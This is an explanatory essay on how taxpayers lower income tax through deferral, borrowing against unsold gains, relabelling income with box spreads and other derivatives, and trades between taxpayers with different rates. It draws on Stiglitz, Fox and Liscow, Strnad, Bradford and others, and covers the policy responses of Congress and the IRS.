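These figures ignore inflation and the limit on interest deductions, but the official model gives similar results. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* finds that the law after the 2025 act subsidises debt-financed investment in the noncorporate sector and for many corporate assets. Land and inventories face the highest effective rates, and research and development has a negative rate. The agency's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* adds that cuts in individual tax rates raise the tax on debt-financed investment, because they make interest deductions less valuable. The 2025 act made such cuts permanent, which weakened the subsidy, but it also allowed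 faster deductions, which strengthened it.

### Borrowing against unsold gains

An owner of appreciated shares in effect has an interest-free loan from the Treasury of the tax she has deferred, but she can't spend it without selling. She can get cash without selling by borrowing from a bank against the shares. Suppose a company founder's shares cost her almost nothing and she wants $1 million to live on. If she raises it by selling, she has to sell $1.25 million of shares, because 20 percent goes in tax. If she borrows the $1 million, she keeps those shares. Suppose she never makes a payment on the loan, the debt and the shares both grow at 5 percent a year, and she dies after twenty years. The shares are then worth $3.32 million and the debt is $2.65 million. Because of step-up at death, her heirs can sell the shares without income tax, repay the bank and keep about $663,000.

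The law professor Edward McCaffery described this strategy as "buy, borrow, die". It resembles buying gold with borrowed money, as in the previous section, but the founder spends the loan on living costs and so generally can't deduct the interest. She also takes a risk, because in this example she comes out ahead only if her shares grow by more than about 3.8 percent a year.

Press reports have made the strategy famous. ProPublica found that the wealth of Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Warren Buffett rose by more than $137 billion between 2014 and 2018, while they reported $5.7 billion of income. Musk has since borrowed $1 billion from his company SpaceX and $500 million from banks, using shares as security.

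Fox and Liscow (2024), in *How Much Do Unrealized Gains and Borrowing Reduce the Income Taxes*, made the first estimate of how common it is, across the whole wealth distribution, to borrow instead of selling assets. They used the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which deliberately includes many rich households. In 2022, the richest 1 percent, those with more than about $14 million, had $1.02 trillion of debt. Unsold gains made up 47 percent of their wealth, so if they had sold a representative mix of their assets instead of borrowing, about $475 billion of gains would have been taxable.

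Their new borrowing was much smaller, at about $62 billion in 2022, or between 1 and 2 percent of their economic income, compared with about 40 percent for new unsold gains. Fox and Liscow calculate that if these households had sold assets instead of taking out the new loans, their average tax rate would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points. Two thirds of their debt was mortgages on first or second homes. Their debt also didn't grow relative to their wealth as they aged, though one would expect it to if they were borrowing until death. More than half of the households owed less than 0.1 percent of their wealth, but about 15 percent owed more than 5 percent, so the strategy may matter a good deal to a minority.

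Fox and Liscow argue that most rich people don't need to borrow because their salaries, dividends and business profits exceed what they spend. They hold on to their assets, a strategy Fox and Liscow call "buy, save, die". This still saves them a lot of tax. Between 2004 and 2022, taxable income was 60 percent of economic income for the richest 1 percent, and about half for the richest 0.1 percent.

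The evidence is weakest for the people in the best-known stories. The survey leaves out the 400 richest Americans on the Forbes list, and Fox and Liscow's estimate that this group owes about $100 billion relies partly on rough calculations from public filings. The survey also interviews different households each time, so the figures for new borrowing come from the growth of each wealth group's total debt, which can hide heavy borrowing by some people when others in the group are repaying.

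The dispute over "buy, borrow, die" became public in 2026. Fox and Liscow's *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'* says the strategy had featured in newspapers and on television, partly thanks to Ray Madoff's book *The Second Estate*. A Washington Post editorial then cited Fox and Liscow's figures and called the strategy a "myth", a reading they also rejected. They consider it a real loophole and see merit in taxing billionaires' loans, as a bill by Senator Ruben Gallego and Representative Dan Goldman would do, but they think such a tax would reach only a small share of untaxed gains. Both camps can agree about deferral itself. Equitable Growth's column *Is Taxing Wealth Possible?* names indefinite deferral, together with step-up at death, as the main reason tax rates fall at the very top.

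### When deferral is worth little

Deferral saves the taxpayer interest, so it is worth less when interest rates are low. Stiglitz noted that three-month Treasury bills paid on average less than 0.75 percent a year above inflation between 1950 and 1984. He concluded that the government loses relatively little if it waits five, ten or even twenty years for a tax. At 0.75 percent, a delay of twenty years costs the government about $14 on a $100 tax. The taxpayer may gain much more if private lenders charge her a higher rate or refuse to lend to her. Stiglitz suggested that the government might improve the capital market by lending to such taxpayers through the tax system.

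His calculation suits a tax bill that rises with prices. But the tax on a gain that has already accrued is fixed in dollars, so inflation also erodes its value. At an interest rate of 5 percent including inflation, the same twenty-year delay costs the Treasury about $62.

Fox and Liscow estimated the value of deferral for gains that people eventually realize. Tax data for 2014 and 2015 put the average holding period at about eight years, though the data gave no holding period for most gains. If an asset grows at 3 percent a year, roughly the average return on one-year Treasury debt since 1989, holding it for eight years cuts a 20 percent tax rate to the equivalent of 18.4 percent. At 8 percent growth, the equivalent rate is about 16 percent. As long as people eventually sell, these numbers fit Stiglitz's view that most of the gain from avoidance comes from differences between tax rates rather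 than postponement. People who never sell can postpone the tax until the step-up in basis at death.

Deferral can also leave a taxpayer worse off if tax rates rise. In the table above, expensing left the owner with $66, compared with $63.60 under an ordinary income tax. If the rate rose from 40 to just over 42 percent before she received her $110, she would lose that advantage. Over ten years, the rate could rise to about 59 percent before she lost it, because the interest she saves accumulates.

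Korinek and Stiglitz (2009), in *Dividend taxation and intertemporal tax arbitrage*, study companies in this position. A mature company that retains its profits defers its shareholders' dividend tax. If the tax rate never changes, this has no effect on the company's investment decisions, for the same reason that expensing exempts the return. An expected increase does affect them. In 2003, Congress cut the top federal rate on dividends from 38.6 to 15 percent, but only temporarily. If shareholders were certain that the old rate would return next year and could earn 10 percent elsewhere, a company should pay out its cash unless it had a project returning at least 52 percent:

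1.10 × (1 − 0.15) ÷ (1 − 0.386) ≈ 1.52

Korinek and Stiglitz cite Microsoft's $32 billion special dividend in 2004, when John Kerry was running for president and critics of the tax cut wanted to repeal it early. We can't tell from one dividend how much tax influenced the decision, but other studies they cite found that both regular and special dividends rose after the cut.

Finally, deferral may just move the tax to someone else. Halperin and Warren call this "counterparty deferral", and one of their examples is pay that an employer promises for a later date. Suppose a company owes an executive $100 and both have a marginal rate of 40 percent. If it pays now, she keeps $60, invests it at 10 percent and has $63.60 after tax a year later. If it pays in a year, it can't deduct the $100 yet, so it has $60 left after tax, which also grows to $63.60. The company can then afford to pay her $106,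 because the deduction saves it $42.40. She pays 40 percent of the $106 in tax and keeps $63.60. Postponing her tax gained her nothing, because the company paid tax on the investment income in her place.

If the employer is a university that pays no tax, the $100 grows to $110 and she keeps $66. Halperin and Warren show that, contrary to a common claim, the employer's delayed deduction does not cancel the benefit of her delayed tax. The university has no use for a deduction. She gains because the university pays no tax on the $10 that her salary earns while she waits.

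## How is one kind of income turned into another?

An investor who has to pay her tax now may still be able to change the legal category of her income, which determines its tax rate. In 2026, an American in the top bracket pays federal tax of 37 percent on interest and wages, 20 percent on long-term gains and most dividends, and nothing on interest from state and local bonds. Investors can use financial markets to receive the same cash on the same day under several of these categories. Conversion means choosing a lightly taxed category for income that would otherwise be taxed at a high rate.

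Stiglitz saw no economic reason to distinguish interest from capital gains, because both are returns on capital. Suppose a one-year bond costs $100 and pays back $105, of which $5 is interest. Another pays no interest, costs $95.24 and pays back $100. The buyer earns 5 percent either way, but the second bond's return comes as a rise in price. Bradford (1996) recalls in *Fixing Capital Gains* that American holders of bonds like the second once reported no income from them until they matured, however many years that took. The law now treats the discount as interest that builds up over the bond's life.

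What counts as a gain also depends on the unit of measurement. If a saver lends $100 for a year at 5 percent while prices rise by 3 percent, she has $5 of interest in dollar terms and no gain or loss on the loan itself. In terms of what money buys, she has lost about 3 percent of her $100, and her total return is about 2 percent. Stiglitz considered consumption a better unit for tax purposes than money. Measured in consumption, even interest is a poor guide to income, although the tax rules for other contracts often try to match it. If a loan pays 3.5 percent when inflation is 3 percent, roughly the margin that Bradford gives for US Treasury bills, a tax of more than about 14 percent on the interest leaves the lender able to buy less than before she made the loan.

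### A loan made of options

The riskless options trade in the section on Stiglitz's methods combined a $100 share with two options at $105: a put, or right to sell, that the investor bought, and a call, or right to buy, that she sold. A safe bond that pays $105 in a year gives her the same cash however the share moves, so in a market without trading costs the package and the bond must have the same price. If the package were cheaper, traders would buy it, sell the bond short and pocket the difference. This result is called put-call parity:

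S + P − C = T

Here S is the price of a share that pays no dividend before the options expire. P and C are the prices of a put and a call with the same fixed price and date, and T is the price of a safe bond that pays the fixed price on that date. Rearranging the terms shows that an investor can build any of the four assets from the other three. For example, buying the bond and the call and selling the put gives her all the gains and losses of a share she doesn't own. People have used this idea to get around rules that look at form rather than substance. Knoll (2002), in *Put-Call Parity and the Law*, traces the practice back to medieval England and the forerunner of the modern mortgage.

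An investor can also use options alone to do something that amounts to lending money. If she buys a call and sells a put at $100, she has in effect promised to buy the share for $100, because either she or the owner of the put will insist on the sale. If she also sells a call and buys a put at $200, she has promised to sell it for $200. Together the four options, which traders call a box spread, pay her $100 whatever the share is worth. If they expire in a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, they should cost about $95.24. In an example from Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, a box that costs $378 pays $400. The firm points out that the $22 is purely a return for waiting, yet the box is not a debt instrument, because nobody has borrowed anything.

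The tax therefore depends on how the income is labeled. Suppose an investor in the top bracket puts $1 million into a safe one-year position at 5 percent. The middle row of the table applies a rule for certain exchange-traded options, which treats 60 percent of any gain as long-term and 40 percent as short-term, no matter how long the investor held the options.

| Label on the $50,000 return | Federal tax | Left after tax | Return after tax |
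|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | $18,500 | $31,500 | 3.15% |
| Gain under the 60/40 rule | $13,400 | $36,600 | 3.66% |
| Long-term capital gain | $10,000 | $40,000 | 4.00% |

The public can now use the strategy in the last row through an exchange-traded fund (ETF), whose shares trade on a stock exchange. The Alpha Architect 1-3 Month Box ETF (BOXX) holds box spreads. It returned 5.07 percent a year from December 2022 to February 2024, compared with 4.98 percent for a large Treasury bill fund, according to Financial Advisor's *T-Bills Without Tax Bills*. The Treasury bill fund pays out taxable interest every month. BOXX had distributed no taxable income, partly because a 1969 law lets a fund hand appreciated securities to a departing investor without realizing the gain. At the top tax rates, someone who sold BOXX after a year would keep about 4.1 percent a year, compared with 3.1 percent from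 the bills. By November 2025 the fund held $8.8 billion, according to ETF.com's *BOXX ETF Doubles in Size as Investors Chase Tax-Efficient Yield* (sumit, 2025).

Congress had tried to stop such trades in 1993. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1258. Recharacterization of gain from certain financial transactions*, a capital gain from a "conversion transaction" becomes ordinary income, up to the interest that the investor's money would have earned in the meantime. The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Gimmick in a BOXX*, written by a former congressional staffer who helped draft that rule, places BOXX among the tricks it was meant to stop. Tax Notes (2024) argued that the fund could even become a tax trap. If the IRS wins, shareholders in most states would probably do worse than if they had bought Treasury bills.

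Dechert's *IRS Guidance On Investment Fund Tax Strategies* (2026) describes a notice of September 28, 2026, in which the Treasury and the IRS expressed concern about box-spread funds and said they were considering new guidance. The notice also covers investors who hold two offsetting positions, one producing capital gain or loss and the other ordinary gain or loss. Like Stiglitz's trade of short-term losses against long-term gains, this can let a top-rate investor deduct a loss at 37 percent and pay 20 percent on an equal gain. In another strategy, a trader opens and closes a foreign-currency contract on the same day and chooses at the close whether to treat the result as capital or ordinary, when she already knows whether she has made or lost money.

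### The condition for labels not to matter

Warren (1993), in *Financial Contract Innovation and Income Tax Policy*, traced the weakness to the distinction between fixed and contingent payments. The law taxes a fixed payment, such as interest on a bond, as it builds up. It generally taxes a contingent payment, such as the profit on an option, only on realization. By the early 1990s, banks were taking contracts apart and recombining the pieces. For example, they sold the interest and the principal of government bonds separately, and issued debt whose interest depended on a stock index. Warren argued that the distinction had never been fully coherent. Put-call parity shows why, because contingent payments can add up to a fixed one. Warren was writing about timing and set aside the difference between capital gains and ordinary income, but the same argument applies to rates.

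Strnad (1994), in *Taxing New Financial Products*, asked what a tax system would need to keep investors from lowering their tax by splitting or combining transactions. It must be universal, so that every transaction has a tax treatment, and consistent, so that changing the form of a transaction doesn't change the tax. The simplest way to achieve both is a tax that is also linear, or additive, meaning that the tax on a bundle equals the sum of the taxes on its parts. Otherwise, investors will buy whichever is taxed less, the bundle or the parts. Bradford applies the condition to taxable income rather than to the tax itself, so that combining two sets of transactions must add up their taxable incomes, and doubling every transaction must double the total. This condition does not address the gains available from graduated rates.

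The package of a share and two options illustrates the condition. Suppose the put and the call each cost $8 and the share ends the year at $130.

| | Cost | Value after a year | Gain or loss | Interest at 5% on the cost | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | $100 | $130 | $30 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Put bought | $8 | $0 | −$8 | $0.40 | −$8.40 |
| Call sold | −$8 | −$25 | −$17 | −$0.40 | −$16.60 |
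| Package | $100 | $105 | $5 | $5.00 | $0.00 |

If the law taxes interest at 37 percent and everything else at 20 percent, the owner of the equivalent bond pays $1.85 and the owner of the package pays $1. Raising the rate on options alone to 37 percent wouldn't make the taxes equal. The package's owner would save a net $3.25 in tax if the share ended at $130 and pay $5.25 if it ended at $80, even though the package earns $5 either way. If each instrument has a single rate, the package and the bond always bear the same tax only if shares, options and bonds are all taxed at the same rate.

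Bradford found a less demanding solution, shown in the last two columns. The interest on what each piece cost adds up to the bond's $5, and the remaining gains and losses cancel. The government could therefore tax the interest part of every return at 37 percent and the rest at some other rate, including zero, without giving anyone a reason to prefer the package. The second rate would have to apply equally to gains and losses, and lawmakers would have to set it before anyone knew the outcome. Bradford's solution divides the return on each contract, whereas US law distinguishes between types of contract. Schizer, in *Balance in the Taxation of Derivative Securities*, considers full consistency unattainable and would keep only the requirement that the government treat gains and losses on each risky position alike, even if it taxes similar positions differently.

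The US income tax deliberately violates additivity. Under the $3,000 limit on capital losses, an investor who is exactly at the limit and doubles every trade has twice the loss but can't deduct any more this year. Bradford argues that the present system needs such limits. If the rules were additive but still taxed equivalent positions differently, an investor who profited from a small hedge could increase her profit indefinitely by enlarging the hedge. The limits prevent this, but they also deny prompt deductions to people who have really lost money.

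### Splitting a contract or taxing it whole

Courts and tax officials have to fit each new contract into the existing categories, which may mean splitting a transaction or combining several. Warren (2004), in *U.S. Income Taxation of New Financial Products*, lists this as the first of four main responses to financial innovation. The others are taxing changes in market value, taxing an assumed return and giving officials powers to counter avoidance.

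A company can deduct more interest by splitting a convertible bond, which its owner can exchange for the company's shares, into an ordinary bond and a right to buy shares. Suppose the company would have to pay 5 percent on an ordinary one-year bond, but can sell a convertible for $100 that pays only 2 percent. Without the right to exchange, the promise of $102 in a year is worth $97.14, so the buyer is paying $2.86 for that right. US law generally treats an ordinary convertible as a single debt, and the company deducts $2 of interest. If it sells the bond and the right to buy shares separately, the $2.86 discount on the bond also counts as interest, so it deducts $4.86. *The Tax (Dis)Advantage Of A Firm Issuing Options On Its Own Stock* shows that companies do better for tax purposes by issuing the two pieces than by issuing an equivalent convertible.

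A company can raise its own tax by accidentally converting one kind of income into another. By put-call parity, a company that sells a put on its own shares is in the same position as one that has bought a share, borrowed money and sold a call. It could deduct the interest if it borrowed openly, but it gets no deduction for the interest built into the price of the put. One paper roughly estimates that a single issue of puts probably cost the computer maker Dell more than $60 million in present value.

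A rule that split every convertible security into parts would still have to specify the parts. By put-call parity, a bond plus a call is worth the same as a share plus a put. The same security can therefore be treated as either a debt with a right to take shares instead or a shareholding with a right to take cash instead. The company can deduct interest under the first treatment but not the second. Strnad showed that one method of splitting gives every contract a single tax result if the tax is also additive, but found that the special treatment of certain assets makes the method impractical under current law.

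Taxing several positions as a whole avoids this ambiguity but requires deciding which positions belong together. Strnad's working paper *Choosing a Tax Treatment for New Financial Products* therefore also requires continuity: a small change in a portfolio must not cause a jump in its tax. Otherwise people will arrange their portfolios to fall just on the favourable side of the jump.

Hedge funds, for example, trade so often that most of their profits are short-term gains, which investors must report every year. *Transaction-Specific Tax Reform in Three Steps* (Brennan and Schizer 2024) describes how banks sold contracts that paid the same return without the annual tax. Suppose a fund would earn an investor $100,000 a year for three years. If she owns a stake in it, she pays $37,000 a year, or $111,000 in total. If she instead has a contract that pays $300,000 at the end, she owes $60,000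 then. The bank buys a stake in the fund to cover its promise. It pays little or no tax on the arrangement because, for a securities dealer, the income from the fund and the loss on the contract are both ordinary and offset each other.

In 1999 Congress decided to tax part of the gain on such contracts as ordinary income and to charge interest for the delay. The rule applies if the contract gives the investor "substantially all" of the fund's risk of loss and opportunity for gain. Almost 25 years later, the Treasury had still not issued regulations explaining how much counts as "substantially all."

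Brennan and Schizer also show that a more exact test can be easy to manipulate. In other rules, the Treasury has begun to use delta, the change in a contract's value when the price of the underlying asset changes by a dollar. Adding a clause that ends the contract if the price reaches a certain level can distort delta while the contract remains a close substitute for the asset. Brennan and Schizer would compare the values of the two positions instead. Strnad concluded that, unless Congress rewrote the tax laws on a large scale, officials should make rules for new products case by case.

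### Pay for work

People can also relabel income from their own work. An owner who works in her company provides both labour and capital, and she has considerable freedom to decide how much of its income to call salary. Many American owners use an S corporation, whose profits go straight onto the owners' personal tax returns. Suppose the owner of a large roofing business takes $100,000 as profit instead of salary. She saves up to $3,800 of Medicare tax, because owners who work in an S corporation generally don't owe it on their profits. If she also qualifies for a 20 percent deduction that applies to business profit but not to wages, she saves another $7,400 of income tax at the top rate.

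The IRS can insist that an owner-manager take a reasonable salary, but it cannot directly measure what her work was worth, because the company's income combines what her labour and her capital produced. Norway had the same difficulty, and its 2006 reform tried to make it unimportant whether owner-managers labelled their income as wages or as a return on capital.

Managers of private equity funds, which buy and resell whole companies, can have pay for their work taxed as capital gains. They usually receive about a fifth of the fund's profits, known as carried interest. Because they receive it as partners in the fund, it is taxed as the same kind of income that the fund earned. Suppose a manager's share is $10 million and comes from companies that the fund owned for more than three years, the minimum since 2018 for carried interest to be taxed at the long-term capital gains rate. She owes $2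 million at that rate, but would owe $3.7 million on a $10 million bonus.

Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick (2019), in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, estimated how much business profit is really a return to the owner's work and skill. They linked the tax records of 11 million American firms to their owners, who report the firms' profits on their own tax returns. When an owner retired or died early, the firm's profit fell by about three quarters. If the profit had come mainly from buildings, machines or other capital, most of it should have continued. The result shows that profit is a poor guide to how much income comes from capital. It doesn't measure avoidance, because much of this profit would have faced a similar income tax if paid as salary, and owners have other reasons to take it as profit.

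### When the difference in rates is deliberate

Congress taxes some kinds of income differently on purpose, as Stiglitz recognised in the case of risky ventures. Someone who buys shares in a new company and pays 20 percent on her gain has done what the low rate was meant to reward. An investor in box spreads pays the same 20 percent without taking a business risk, and the government gives up revenue without encouraging more risky ventures. Economists would call both investors tax avoiders if tax shaped their choices, so the term doesn't settle whether the government should object. Stiglitz did not examine the arguments for each provision, but he acknowledged that anyone evaluating these activities has to consider whether they defeat the provision's purpose.

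The 2026 notice makes a similar distinction. According to the National Law Review's *IRS and the Treasury Issue Guidance on Certain Investment Strategies of ETFs* (2026), the notice treats plain direct indexing, in which investors sell the stocks in an index that have fallen and keep those that have risen, as conventional planning. It is concerned with investors who seek capital gains and ordinary losses from offsetting positions. Both kinds of investor save tax by choosing which gains and losses to realize, so the distinction depends on a judgement about what Congress intended.

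Brennan and Schizer would first ask what the rate ought to be. If planning lowers the rate on some activity from an official 40 percent to 25 percent, it does harm if 40 percent is right but brings the tax closer to where it should be if 25 percent is right. Even in the second case, taxpayers spend money on advisers and accept awkward contracts to get the lower rate, and Congress could reach it with less waste by cutting the official rate.

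## How can two taxpayers together pay less, and who gains?

A loan or a sale has two sides, so a trade that lowers one person's tax can raise someone else's. Suppose a man borrows $100 at 10 percent to buy shares. He deducts $10 of interest, and his lender reports $10 of income. If both have a marginal rate of 50 percent, the borrower's tax falls by $5 and the lender's rises by $5, so the two together save nothing. If the lender is a pension fund that pays no tax, the borrower still saves $5 and the lender owes nothing, so together they pay $5 less.

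Stiglitz therefore asked which tax savings remain after counting everyone's tax, including that of the people on the other side of the trade. This led him to think that differences in tax rates matter more than postponing tax.

### Why high-bracket taxpayers should own the gold

Suppose the price of gold is certain to rise by 10 percent this year, and long-term gains are taxed at 40 percent of the ordinary rate, as in Stiglitz's other examples. An untaxed pension fund could buy $100 of gold and earn $10. Instead it lends the $100 at 10 percent to a woman whose marginal tax rate is 50 percent, and she buys the gold.

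Her $10 of interest costs her $5 after the deduction. She sells the gold for a $10 gain, pays 20 percent tax on it and keeps $8. She makes $3 without using her own money, and the fund earns the same $10 as before. The Treasury collects $2 on the gain and gives up $5 on the interest, so it loses the same $3 that she makes.

The general formula needs the lender's marginal rate tA, the borrower's marginal rate tB and the rate g at which the asset gains value. The lender asks for an interest rate r* that leaves her as well off as if she had bought the gold herself:

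r* × (1 − tA) = g × (1 − 0.4tA)

For each dollar of gold, the borrower keeps g × (1 − 0.4tB) of the gain and pays r* × (1 − tB) in interest after tax. Substituting the lender's r* gives the borrower's profit:

0.6 × g × (tB − tA) ÷ (1 − tA)

With the numbers above, the borrower's profit is 0.6 × 10 percent × 0.5, or $3 on $100. If the lender pays 30 percent, she has to charge about 12.6 percent, and the borrower's profit falls to $1.71. If they have the same marginal rate, the profit is zero. It would also be zero if the law taxed gains in full, because the 0.6 would then be zero. The trade therefore works only if the two people have different marginal rates and the law taxes the two kinds of income differently.

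At an interest rate of 10 percent, the borrower gets the whole benefit. If the fund charges 12 percent, she keeps $2, the fund earns $2 more than it would have earned on gold, and the Treasury loses $4. At 16 percent, she breaks even. A higher interest rate increases their joint saving because each extra dollar of interest moves a dollar of income from a borrower taxed at 50 percent to a fund that pays no tax.

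The trade would still be profitable at the 2026 US rates of 37 percent on ordinary income and 20 percent on long-term gains. If the shares pay no dividend and rise by 10 percent, a borrower who could deduct all her interest would make $1.70 on each $100.

Stiglitz inferred that people in high tax brackets should own all the assets that yield capital gains, and people in low brackets should lend to them. They should keep trading until they run out of such assets or until the borrowers' deductions and the lenders' interest income have equalized their marginal rates.

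### Choosing when to sell

A difference in tax rates can also make it worthwhile to delay a sale on paper. Suppose a woman owns land that cost her $100 and is now worth $200. Her marginal tax rate is 50 percent, her capital gains rate is 20 percent, and her buyer pays no tax. The interest rate is 10 percent.

If the landowner sells today for $200, she pays $20 in tax and invests the remaining $180 at 5 percent after tax, so she has $189 in a year. Alternatively, the buyer can take control of the land today and complete the purchase next year. The buyer keeps the $200 until then, earns $20 of untaxed interest on it and pays her $220. If she pays tax only on the original $100 gain, she is left with $200, which is $11 more than if she had sold today.

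Most of the $11 comes from the difference in rates. The $180 she would have invested anyway earned 10 percent instead of 5, which is worth $9. The other $2 comes from postponing the $20 of tax, which stayed invested for a year.

To derive the formula, let the land's basis be 1 and its gain g. Let c be the tax rate on gains, and let rA and rB be the interest rates that the seller and the buyer earn after tax. The delayed sale leaves her with (1 + g)(1 + rB) − gc, and the immediate sale leaves her with (1 + g − gc)(1 + rA). The difference is

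(1 + g − gc) × (rB − rA) + g × c × rB

Stiglitz's printed formula omits g from the last term, which seems to be a slip. The omission makes no difference here because the gain equals the basis. But if the land had not risen in value, there would be no tax to postpone, and the printed term would still give a saving of $2.

The result also depends on how the law treats the extra $20. Stiglitz's own formula includes it in the sale price, so the seller pays 20 percent tax on it and her advantage from waiting falls from $11 to $7. If the law treats it as interest and taxes it at 50 percent, her advantage is only $1. It would also be $1 if the buyer were taxed at 50 percent, as she is, and earned 5 percent after tax on the $200. In these last two cases, the $1 is the value of paying $20 of tax a year late.

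Selling early can also reduce two people's combined tax, even if they have the same marginal rate. Suppose a machine has one year of use left and a basis of $1,000, and its owner expected it to bring in $1,100. Demand then doubles, so she now expects $2,200 and the machine is worth $2,000. If she keeps it, she deducts $1,000 next year, reports $1,200 and pays $600 at a 50 percent rate. If she sells it today, she pays 20 percent of her $1,000 gain, or $200. The buyer can deduct the full $2,000 he paid, so he reports $200 next year and pays $100.

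Together they pay $300 instead of $600, although $200 of it is due a year earlier. The sale has turned $1,000 of the machine's future income into a capital gain. If the law taxed gains at the full rate, they would pay $500 now and $100 later, and the seller would do better to keep the machine. Stiglitz thought the usual analysis was wrong to count only the cost of paying the gains tax early and ignore the buyer's larger deductions.

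### Methods that survive a single tax rate

Borrowing against appreciating assets gains the borrower nothing if everyone has the same marginal tax rate. Suppose a woman borrows $100 against her gold, and she and her lender both pay 50 percent. The lender could earn $8 after tax by owning $100 of gold himself, so he charges 16 percent interest, which also leaves him with $8 after tax. The interest costs her $8 after her deduction, the same amount she keeps from the gold.

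Stiglitz's hedging methods don't require the taxpayers to differ. Suppose shares x and y always move together. Ann buys x and sells y short, while Ben buys y and sells x short, so each takes the other side of the other's trades. If both prices fall, Ann sells x at a short-term loss just before the minimum holding period ends, and Ben does the same with y. To stay hedged until the period ends, Ann buys y and Ben buys x. Both then close their short positions at a long-term gain.

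The same trick works with futures contracts, in which one person's gain is always another's loss. Ann sells Ben a contract for wheat, and Ben sells her a contract for some commodity whose price moves with wheat. If both prices rise by $10,000, Ann loses on wheat and gains on the other contract, and Ben does the reverse. Before the holding period ends, each passes the losing contract to a third trader, who also keeps them hedged for the moment. Gains and losses each total $20,000, so nobody has any net income. But if both can deduct their losses in full at 50 percent and pay 20 percent on their gains, the Treasury gives up $10,000 and collects $4,000.

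Two taxpayers can also postpone tax by trading with each other. If Ann owns share x, Ben owns share y and both shares have fallen in value, they can swap them on December 31. Each reports a loss this year and bears the same risk as before. Someone who keeps a growing company instead of selling it also postpones tax, and this doesn't increase anyone else's tax.

### Untaxed institutions, families and countries

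Pension funds, charities and foreigners whom the United States doesn't tax make useful trading partners because they can receive income that would otherwise be highly taxed without paying tax on it. Shaviro's *More Revenues, Less Distortion?* describes corporate shelters in which the US rules assign "phantom income" to a foreign participant, who owes no US tax on it, and matching losses to an American company.

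Partners can also divide an investment's tax losses and taxable profits between them. Suppose a building produces a $100 tax loss in its first years and a $100 taxable profit later. If the contract gives the loss to a partner with a 50 percent tax rate and the profit to an untaxed partner, the Treasury gives up $50 and gets none of it back. Stiglitz used this kind of contract to qualify his suggestion that the government might be a good lender to taxpayers. A private lender can ask a firm's owner to guarantee the loan personally, while the government can earn a negative return on its "loan" of deferred tax.

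Families don't have to bargain over the benefit, since the money stays in the household. But they can shift only so much income before a child or trust uses up its low tax brackets. The couple with eight trusts in Stiglitz's example could have cut their average tax rate from 47.9 to 35.7 percent. Since 1986, US law has taxed most of a young child's investment income at the parents' rate.

Companies that operate in several countries can exploit differences in the countries' definitions as well as their rates. The United States treats a company as resident if it was incorporated there, and the United Kingdom does so if it is managed there. Shaviro explains that a company incorporated in the United States and managed from Britain could be resident in both. If it made a $100 loss and both countries taxed profits at 30 percent, its owners could deduct the loss from other group profits in each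 country and save $60. The United States stopped this in 1986 and Britain some years later.

A similar method uses an aircraft lease. France gave depreciation deductions to the holder of legal title, while US law sometimes gave them to whoever in substance bore the risks of ownership. With a long lease, a French company and an American company could both deduct the full price of the same aircraft. Companies also use "hybrid" payments, which count as interest in one country and as a dividend in another. If the payer deducts $100 at 30 percent and the American recipient pays 15 percent tax on it as a dividend, together they save $15.

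Shaviro points out that such deals aren't arbitrage in the economist's sense, because the company owns a real aircraft or a real business and has no offsetting position. Each country's rules may also be reasonable on their own. France's test is simpler to apply, and the American test follows economic ownership more closely.

### When prices adjust

In the examples so far, the prices of gold and land have not changed when people traded to save tax. Stiglitz left out such price changes, but they help determine who gains.

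The tax-exempt bonds of American states and cities are the standard example. Suppose a taxable bond pays 10 percent and everyone has a marginal rate of 40 percent. An investor keeps $6 of interest after tax on $100 of taxable bonds. If an equally safe exempt bond paid more than 6 percent, everyone would want it, and cities could sell their bonds at a lower yield. If it paid less, nobody would buy it. The exempt yield therefore settles at 6 percent.

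The holder of the exempt bond sends no money to the Treasury, but she earns 4 percentage points less than on a taxable bond. Economists call this reduction in the return before tax an implicit tax. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 4* (2002), a set of course notes on taxation, the implicit tax rate is the difference between the two yields divided by the taxable one:

(10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 40 percent

A tax-exempt bond pays less interest than a comparable taxable bond, and the difference is an implicit tax on the investor. Unlike an ordinary tax, it goes to the issuer of the bond. The investor is no better off than if the exemption didn't exist.

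Now suppose that some people pay 40 percent and others 20 percent, and that high-bracket investors can't buy all the exempt bonds cities want to sell. Cities then have to attract buyers who pay 20 percent. Those buyers keep $8 on a taxable bond, so the exempt yield has to rise to 8 percent. The marginal buyer is the person who is only just willing to buy, and everyone else receives the yield she requires. The implicit tax rate is now 20 percent, and high-bracket investors earn 8 percent where they would have accepted 6.

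| On $100 of exempt bonds held by a 40 percent taxpayer | Marginal buyer pays 40 percent | Marginal buyer pays 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Interest the city saves each year | $4 | $2 |
| Investor's gain | none | $2 |
| Tax the Treasury gives up | $4 | $4 |

In the second case, the Treasury spends $4 to save the city $2. An investor gains from exempt bonds if their own marginal tax rate is higher than the implicit one. A pension fund would lose by buying exempt bonds at a yield of 8 percent, because it keeps the full 10 percent on taxable ones. Investors therefore separate by tax rate into what economists call tax clienteles. Other tax preferences have implicit taxes too. In the MIT notes, workers accept lower total pay if more of it comes in a tax-favoured form, and land may cost more in countries that offer foreign companies special tax incentives.

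The gold trade changes in the same way. If enough people with a 50 percent rate can borrow at 10 percent, they will bid up the price of gold until the trade is no longer profitable. Borrowing costs them 5 percent after tax, so they will accept gold that rises by only 6.25 percent a year, which leaves them 5 percent after tax. If the price next year will be $110, they will pay about $103.53 today. The people who owned gold before the price rose get the benefit, and later buyers earn an ordinary return after tax. A shelter's advertised tax savings may therefore be a poor guide to what an investor will gain by buying in now.

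### Who gains from exempt bonds in practice

The American market for exempt bonds was worth an estimated $4.2 trillion at the end of 2024, according to Brosy's *If Congress Makes Muni Bonds Taxable*, which also cites an estimate that ending the exemption could raise $250 billion over ten years. Brosy says in Devitt's *Interest Costs Could Eat Into City State Budgets* (2025) that the exemption costs the federal government more than states and localities receive from it. In 2013, the wealthiest 0.5 percent of investors held 42 percent of the bonds. These facts fit the second column of the table, although the share of bonds that investors hold doesn't by itself measure how much they gain.

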